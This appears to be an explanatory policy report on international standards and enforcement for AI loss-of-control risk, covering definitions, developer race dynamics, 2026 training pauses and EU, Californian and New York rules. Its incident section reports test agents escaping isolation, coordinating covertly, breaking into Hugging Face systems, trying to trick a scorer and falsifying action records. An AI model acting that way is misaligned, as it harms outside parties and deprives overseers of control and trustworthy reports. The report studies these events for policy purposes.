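# Shared International Standards for AI Loss-of-Control Risk and Their Enforcement Across Developers

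## What is loss of control, and what would a shared standard for it be?

In AI safety, loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The worry centres on frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These developers are spread across more than one country, and each decides much of its own response to the risk. A shared standard would replace part of that discretion with one agreed document, precise enough for an outsider to check whether a developer in California and a developer in Beijing had done the same thing. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), no established risk-management standard existed in mid-2026 for general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide variety of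 tasks).

### Definitions and degrees

Anyone drafting such a standard faces a disagreement over whether loss of control has to be permanent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the two most widely backed definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which would include a loss lasting only an afternoon. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report requires that one or more systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Carlucci and colleagues list the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), among the works that reserve the term for permanent loss. More than 100 independent experts guided that edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international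 organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

Writers also differ on how capable a system would have to be for people to lose control of it. Some have only superintelligence in mind, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires just a "sufficiently capable machine".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, went through these definitions for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus that a policymaker could act on. They proposed degrees instead. They took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Economic impact stood in for both. Three groups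 came out:

- Deviation: events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. They fall below the level of economic damage at which the US government counts something as a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control: events that do great damage and are difficult, though possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: events of the greatest severity that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction.

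Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough. Degrees are still more useful to a standard than a single definition, because nobody can inspect for Strict loss of control after the fact. A standard has to address the milder events and the conditions that precede them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses a graded scale, and at Level 5, the worst, corrective measures no longer work. According to the paper, loss of control would most likely emerge gradually.

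Carlucci and colleagues add a time limit to the definition. They study AI systems used inside the company that built them, and define loss of control there as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes the systems make in time to prevent serious harm. This definition has the advantage that someone could measure it, by comparing how quickly the system can do damage with how quickly people can notice and stop it.

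### Misuse and ordinary malfunction

In misuse, a person directs the system towards harm. A criminal who gets a model to write malicious software, for example, has not lost control of it. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, though, because people could also cause loss of control on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* gives the example of someone deliberately releasing a highly agentic system, one that pursues goals through its own actions with little supervision. A person would choose to release the system, but nobody would direct what it did afterwards.

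Loss of control differs from an ordinary malfunction in whether people can still step in. An ordinary malfunction is a fault that people can find and fix, such as a customer-service chatbot that quotes the wrong refund policy. Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control could result from a malfunction as well as from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In their view, a malfunction could set it off once a system has enough access, resources and permissions, and such malfunctions would still occur even if researchers solved alignment.

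A definition that ignores this point is too broad. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes many software bugs. Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms would lead people to dismiss the risk as speculative.

### How likely, and how soon

Experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. According to Computer Weekly, the safety report's position as of February 2026 was that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control and that it was unclear when they might. Stix and colleagues think it highly likely that society will eventually face a loss-of-control threat, but they decline to estimate the probability of any scenario.

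Carlucci and colleagues explain why loss-of-control risk is hard to quantify. Analysts of cyberattacks can break an attack into known steps and estimate each one from decades of records, but loss of control has no accepted list of steps, no catastrophic case to count, and no mature test of what a system is inclined to do. Public bodies have therefore set different priorities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contrasts South Korea's AI Safety Institute, whose mandate includes loss of control, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

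The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A standard can ease the dilemma somewhat if its heavier demands begin only when a developer's systems reach some measured level. People can then agree on what the standard should require at that level even if they disagree about when systems will reach it.

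### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. The tests involved tens of thousands of agents, running copies of a model that act on a computer by themselves. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that no person had directed them to do so.

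The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models. According to a later Hugging Face statement, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and read some operational metadata about searches. They had also taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider. At OpenAI they gained full administrator access to a research cluster, but the company says that customer data and products were unaffected. Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, while OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights (its trained parameters) and delayed training runs for its most advanced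 models.

The order in which the companies discovered the intrusion is more troubling than the damage. Hugging Face detected it and shut the agents out on July 13, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion a day later. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant that was.

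OpenAI then let in two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings from six days on site in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

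The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not contain the check they were trying to get past.

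These models write out their reasoning as they work, and many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. Most continued anyway, though one withdrew and a few held back from particular steps. The investigators found between three and six agents that raised the possibility of alerting a person in their reasoning, but none did so. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified records of their own actions. These falsifications were all small tests and easy to spot. They were aimed at the scorer, and the investigators saw little reasoning about hiding from people.

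Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of these findings. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

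The incident was not loss of control in the sense of the International AI Safety Report, since people did regain control. It looks like a Deviation on the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. The test that Carlucci and colleagues propose points more toward loss of control, because nobody at OpenAI stepped in before the agents were inside another company's systems. Human action also doesn't fully explain why the attack faded. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12, and the investigators do not know why. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair.

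### Policy, standard, law and treaty

A company policy is a promise about the company's own conduct. The company writes it, can rewrite it, and judges whether it has kept it. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks of this sort, and Carlucci and colleagues examined a composite of them for gaps. They found that several important responsibilities had no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict a system. Each company may well have assigned these responsibilities internally, but outsiders cannot tell.

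A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies what a company must measure, do or show, precisely enough for someone else to check. Companies, engineers and public officials often draft it together. On its own it is voluntary. A law binds everyone within a jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and regulators and courts enforce it. A treaty binds the countries that join it, and usually applies to a company only when that company's government writes the treaty's terms into domestic rules. California and the EU already have rules that name loss of control, but Carlucci and colleagues judge that neither defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

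Electrical wiring shows how a voluntary standard can gain force. In the United States, the National Fire Protection Association, a private non-profit, publishes a National Electrical Code written by wiring experts, but it cannot make builders follow the code. State and city governments make it compulsory by passing laws that refer to it. Where no law applies, a client can require it in a contract, and an insurer can refuse to cover a house whose wiring doesn't meet it. An AI standard could gain force in the same ways, for instance if a cloud provider made compliance a condition of renting its computers.

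### The four parts of an enforceable standard

An enforceable standard needs four parts: a trigger, a requirement, a check and a consequence. Wiring rules are effective because they specify when they apply, what the electrician must do, who inspects the work and what happens if it fails.

For wiring, the trigger might be the installation of a new circuit. For AI, it would be a threshold, meaning a measured level of computing, capability or speed of progress (including progress that AI systems bring about) at which further requirements apply. The choice of trigger matters because a standard that applied only when a product went on sale would have missed the model behind most of the July attack, which was never meant for release.

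The requirement is what the developer must then do or demonstrate. To turn the aim of keeping test agents isolated into a requirement, a standard would have to state what counts as isolation, which test proves it, and how soon a warning must reach someone with the authority to stop the run. In July the monitoring delay was a matter of days. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute delay in the public record and question whether that is adequate, given how fast agents act.

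Someone other than the developer has to verify whether the developer has met the requirement. The METR investigation is encouraging because three outsiders learned a great deal in under a week. But they came after the event, on terms OpenAI had agreed to, and by invitation, which a building inspector does not need.

The consequence is what happens to a developer that breaches the standard, and enforcement means imposing it. In many places, an electrician whose work fails inspection cannot get the power connected. OpenAI accepted real setbacks when it quarantined its model and delayed training runs, but it did so by choice, and another company might have chosen otherwise. Under an enforceable standard, the developer could not refuse the consequence, whether that was a fine or being denied a market, insurance or computing power. Between countries, the consequence is the hardest part of a standard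 to supply. No inspector has authority over two rival governments, and each can respond to the other's breach only with its own measures, such as trade restrictions or withdrawal from the agreement.

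## Why might each company's own safety practices not be enough?

OpenAI held back by choice after the July attack, and a shared standard would add little if every frontier developer reliably did the same. Three separate arguments suggest that not all of them will.

Company leaders mostly talk about competition. Safety work uses time, staff and computing power that a company could use to make its models more capable, so a company that does more of it than its rivals risks falling behind. After the July attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in training. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, states that the company estimates this adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use when they run. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for its next model.

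Even without rivals, a company could spend too little on safety, because most of the people a loss of control would hurt are neither its shareholders nor its customers. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected damage, of which only $500 million would have fallen on the company. A company that considers only its own finances won't pay for it. Economists call this cost to outsiders an externality.

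A developer also can't tell from outside whether a rival is isolating its test agents or reading its monitoring alerts, because training happens inside private data centres. Two companies could each be willing to slow down if the other did, yet both keep hurrying because neither can find out whether the other would.

### Early theory

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built one of the first formal models of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's pace is its skill minus the care it takes. The fastest team wins, and a disaster is more likely if the winner took less care. In this model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill.

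In the model, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader who can see that a rival is nearly level has to drop precautions to stay ahead. This is compatible with the argument that companies know too little about each other, which concerns knowledge of precautions. Learning that a rival is careful can make a company more willing to be careful. If the model is right, a standard that made developers publish their systems' capabilities but not their safeguards could make the race more dangerous.

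In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies might all prefer a careful industry and still fail to produce one. They identified five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a large benefit when everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that takes advantage of others' cooperation, and a bad outcome for all if nobody cooperates. Four of these are payoffs, and a simple game shows how much their order affects whether companies cooperate.

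### Two games between developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The payoffs below, in arbitrary units, stand for everything a company cares about, including its own survival.

| What happens | Payoff to the company in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the company in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies are careful | 3 | 4 |
| The company rushes and its rival is careful | 4 | 3 |
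| Both companies rush | 1 | 1 |
| The company is careful and its rival rushes | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival is careful gets 4 units by rushing and 3 by being careful. If the rival rushes, the company gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing gets the company one more unit in both cases, so both companies rush and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Better information doesn't help, because a company that knew for certain that its rival was careful would still rush.

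A penalty for rushing can change this. Let *p* be the probability that an inspector detects rushing and *F* the penalty, in the same units as the payoffs. The average penalty for rushing is then *p* × *F*. If this is greater than 1, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2. If they catch one in twenty, it has to exceed 20, which may be more than a company has to lose. Moderate penalties can therefore work if inspection is good, but inspection without a penalty has no effect in a single round of this game.

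The stag hunt is based on Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though any of them can catch a hare alone. Here each company gets 4 if both are careful, while a company that rushes alone gets only 3. A company that expects its rival to be careful therefore does best by being careful too, without the threat of a fine. But if it expects its rival to rush, it does best by rushing too, because it gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Both companies being careful and both rushing are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

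Being careful is the better choice for a company only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will be careful too. If *q* is the probability that the rival is careful, the average payoff is 4*q* for being careful and 1 + 2*q* for rushing, so being careful is better when *q* is above one half. That threshold rises if being the only careful company is worse than the table assumes. If the payoff were −4 instead of 0, perhaps because the company would go bankrupt, it would have to be more than 83% sure that its rival would be careful.

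If companies are in a stag hunt, a shared standard could consist largely of trustworthy checks on whether each developer is doing what it agreed to do. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard also needs penalties and somebody with the power to impose them. The first kind of standard is far easier to draft, especially across borders.

Which game real developers are in depends on how much of the harm they expect to bear and how much they value being first. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote on November 30 that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. This pledge suggests a stag hunt, because someone who means it should not want to win by rushing. But a company's payoffs include harm to outsiders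 only if its leaders choose to count it, and the less they count it, the more the game looks like a prisoner's dilemma.

Developers may also have different payoffs. Suppose one has stag hunt preferences and will be cautious if the other is, while the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences and will rush regardless. The first will learn this through accurate verification and rush as well. With several companies in several countries, a single reckless one near the front could be enough to make the others abandon their restraint. This is a strong reason to have penalties available, even if verification would be enough for most developers.

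The contrast is weaker when the game is repeated. Developers train one model after another, so a company can respond to a rival's rushing by rushing in the next round. If both threaten to keep rushing forever once the other rushes, a company that rushes in the prisoner's dilemma gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, compared with 3 in every round if both stay careful. Staying careful is then worthwhile as long as a company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The threat of retaliation deters rushing as the fine does, but only if each company can detect what the other did. It also fails when one round is decisive, either because the winner gains a lead that nobody can close or because the harm is irreversible.

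### What companies did alone in 2026

Two companies each held back on their own in 2026, one of them repeatedly, although the prisoner's dilemma, taken literally, implies that no company would do so.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment for testing it), as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, and to the latest models OpenAI was preparing for release. According to Liu, some of the work had resumed by August 19, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run and using smaller ones to check its safeguards. Altman still expected the next model to come out soon and the delay to affect later ones.

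Another pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume training its most advanced models only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On September 28 it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

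Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model without an incident to prompt it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the announcement. Amodei wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He also said they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the gap to the nearest American rival is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it.

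Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

These decisions count against the most pessimistic version of the race argument, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen under greater pressure. OpenAI paused after its own agents had escaped, a problem any company has many selfish reasons to fix, including legal costs. The known delays lasted weeks, and no leading developer is known to have stayed paused for a year while a rival overtook it.

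Outsiders may also be unable to tell a real pause from a convenient one. Liu describes online commentators who suspected that a "safety pause" might become the industry's standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Others complained that they had no evidence to confirm that OpenAI had finished its security work. Under the LessWrong post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply completed one stage of training and moved its computers to the next, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Neither reader offered evidence, but a rival company deciding whether to slow down would be in much the same position.

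### OpenAI's case for common rules

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI proposed that frontier developers agree on common safety principles, share what they learn about new risks and find ways to reduce race dynamics. It compared the idea to building codes and fire standards. At the time, it wanted minimal additional regulation for most developers and for AI about as capable as the systems of the day.

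By September 2026 the request had become more urgent. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told staff OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach. One obstacle is competition law, which limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Later that month, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for international standards, common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents.

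The November 30 statement makes the competitive argument most directly. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind, and they cite as an example their own September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost". They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and a developer would have to prove its safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without someone to check compliance, the proposal would not be enough even in a stag hunt, where each company would cooperate if it were confident that the others would too.

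Altman and Brockman want to preserve competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. That is reasonable, and it rules out the simplest way to end a race, which is to leave only one developer. However, a company that has to slow down anyway gains from a rule that slows everyone. This doesn't make the argument for common rules wrong, but OpenAI's support for them in a difficult autumn is not strong evidence that it would support them when it was comfortably ahead.

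### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2026 several companies made commitments in their safety frameworks depend on their competitors, or dropped them.

Sabina Nong led the evidence gathering for a comparison of AI companies at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. She described to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, how companies had changed their commitments to pause. Anthropic had promised in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause unilaterally once its models crossed certain safeguard thresholds. Under the version current in July 2026, it would only consider pausing if its competitors did the same. OpenAI had attached similar conditions to pausing. Google DeepMind and Meta had both pledged to pause unilaterally but had since withdrawn the pledge.

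OpenAI had already written in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A company that promises to be careful if its rivals are may be acting in good faith. In a stag hunt, this is a sensible position, and two companies that both hold it need only a reliable way of checking on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same promise commits a company to nothing, because the condition will never be met. An outsider can't tell from the wording alone which of these a company has in mind. A company that wanted its condition to be taken seriously could specify what its rivals would have to do and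 whose judgement it would accept. According to Krishan, the Institute's reviewers found that the companies' calls for a coordinated pause had no defined trigger or adjudicator and that no company was willing to move first, and they dismissed the calls as rhetoric.

That was in July. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed down on their own, so for a few months they were more cautious than their written promises required. But rivals can't plan around restraint that a company hasn't promised, and the company can end it without breaking its word.

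Nong expects companies to "take back their promises more and more." The Institute's panel wants them to make the pause a unilateral commitment again and to push for legislation. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Institute, has some sympathy for people inside the companies, who he thinks feel trapped in the race. He thinks only "binding safety standards on everyone" can work. If he is right that the race traps them, a unilateral promise is the kind a company would find hardest to keep, so legislation is the more useful of the panel's two demands.

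### Grades for nine developers

For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which Nong worked on, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives the overall grades from that edition and from winter 2025, along with grades in the two areas most relevant to loss of control.

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
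|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies that appeared in both editions, four got a lower grade in the later one and one, Meta, got a higher grade. Every company either scored lower on existential safety than it did overall or failed both. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything lasting.

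The grades should carry less weight than an audit would, because they are a panel's opinions and the Institute's chair campaigns for binding rules. They also predate the pauses in the autumn. These limits don't easily explain the differences between companies, though. Two frontier developers got a D+ in existential safety while several others failed, and the lowest-graded companies are American, Chinese and French. If the most careful developer improved its practices, the others' practices would stay the same, and a regulator in any one country could regulate only some of them.

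### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives the most developed argument that good practice can spread without compulsion, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible and publishes its methods, and others copy it because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage. His evidence comes from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

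In the prisoner's dilemma above, this would be a reward for being careful. If the reward is worth more than 1, care becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, as it would with a large enough penalty. The argument is therefore sound in principle, but its force depends on the size of the reward and on what recruits can see. They can reward a company for a published policy, but not for a precaution that nobody outside the company can observe.

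There is some evidence that a cautious company can also succeed commercially. Anthropic had the highest grade in the Index, and Liu reports that its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 exceeded $11.5 billion, against $6.7 billion for OpenAI. Krishan reports that Anthropic had also given up a Pentagon contract in February by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its models. This doesn't show that safety increased revenue, and the causation may run the other way, because rich companies can afford more safety staff. Tegmark raised that possibility about the top three companies but declined to speculate.

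Amodei, the leading advocate of the race to the top, doesn't think it is enough by itself. He admits that a company has more influence on others' safety practices when it leads, but that by leading it also speeds up the whole field. He also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He regards stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he now wants to slow it down. He proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and the pace of development.

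In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and draws its rivals into both. He considers this a poor bargain because he thinks even Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, concedes this but thinks the effect would be weaker. Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but has a small doubt about it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practices they think it values, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about.

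They disagree about how much care is enough. If Anthropic's current precautions would keep a far more capable system under control, then spreading them through the industry would solve much of the problem, and some acceleration may be acceptable in exchange. If not, every company could match Anthropic and still lose control. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards deal with most of the problems of present systems. Anthropic's D+ for existential safety suggests that the Institute's panel shares his doubts about future systems.

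RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives another reason why a worried company might keep going. Suppose its leaders think that things have about an 80% chance of going well if they build advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely. But a rival company's leaders can sincerely believe the same about themselves, so both companies will continue even if both would prefer that everyone stopped.

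### Liability

Lawsuits could make a company pay for harm to outsiders, which the race to the top does not do. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, liability is a penalty, and the chance of detection is the chance that a court traces the harm to the developer and finds it at fault. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey an AI law. He rejects the idea that liability alone could ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks the incentives are misaligned.

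One cause of the mismatch is that a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer with $100 billion in assets stands to lose the same amount whether its system does $100 billion of damage or fifty times as much, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. The threat disappears if nobody survives to sue. Liability is much better suited to events like the July attack, where the victims are identifiable and the damage is small enough for the developer to pay for. Even then, a court has to decide what reasonable care would have been, and it would have little to judge the developer against because there is no agreed standard for isolating or monitoring AI agents.

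## What do existing rules and standards already require?

A court looking for a measure of reasonable care would find several documents that deal with loss of control. The most detailed is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. California has a frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and New York has passed a similar one, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. China released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

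| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's framework | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need annual revenue over $500 million | As in California | Developers, service providers and users of any size | The 20 companies that signed |
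| What they must assess | Loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control | Much as in California | A broad list of risks, including loss of control | Severe risks, which each company identifies |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | None |
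| Regulator | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary means of complying with a binding law | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary pledge |

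Of these five instruments, only the EU's and California's were backed by duties in force in December 2026. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, most recently the White House Accord of September 2026.

The penalties differ greatly for a large company. Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $88,000 a minute. California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation equals roughly 11 minutes of that revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue at the same rate would be about $1.4 billion. A $1 million fine is unlikely to exceed the value of a few weeks' lead, so it would not deter rushing in the prisoner's dilemma even if detection were certain.

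### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act sets broad, binding duties for providers of the most advanced models, and the voluntary Code describes one detailed way to meet them. A company that doesn't sign the Code, as Meta decided not to in July 2025, has to show compliance another way.

Signatories must assess loss of control for every covered model, even if they think it unlikely. According to the European Commission's text, they first define tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They describe the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when one of their models will reach the next one. They then test the model, and may continue to develop, sell or use it only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model or it gets around its safeguards. The AI Office, the part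 of the Commission that supervises these companies, normally receives their reasoning by the time the model goes on the market and, for their most capable models, an update at least every six months.

The Code is the closest thing in force to the four-part standard described earlier. Its weakness is that each company defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories could run the same tests on the same model, reach opposite decisions about whether to proceed, and both comply. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, but the Code gives it no common threshold to judge against.

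The Code also requires companies to protect their models' weights from insider threats, which it defines to include the model itself. However, the full risk assessment is due before a model goes on the market, with only lighter tests at intervals during development. An internal research model, like the one behind most of the July attack, might never undergo the full assessment.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

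The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change the duties of frontier model providers or the fines for breaching them. It postponed a separate part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and law enforcement. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026, and those built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement took effect on August 2, 2026, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

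Two of the amendments do affect frontier developers. The Commission could previously approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. Under the new text, it only assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publishes the result. The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of most AI systems, such as chatbots and agents, that a company builds on its own model. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and impose daily penalties if the company refuses an inspection. These new powers apply to the finished system, but loss of control could begin with a model that is not yet part of any product.

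### California and New York

California's SB 53 works mainly by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and protect their weights. The law does not set the thresholds or forbid a developer to proceed when the risk is high. But a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, which gives its promises some legal force. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore allows a company to withdraw a pledge to pause, as several had by 2026.

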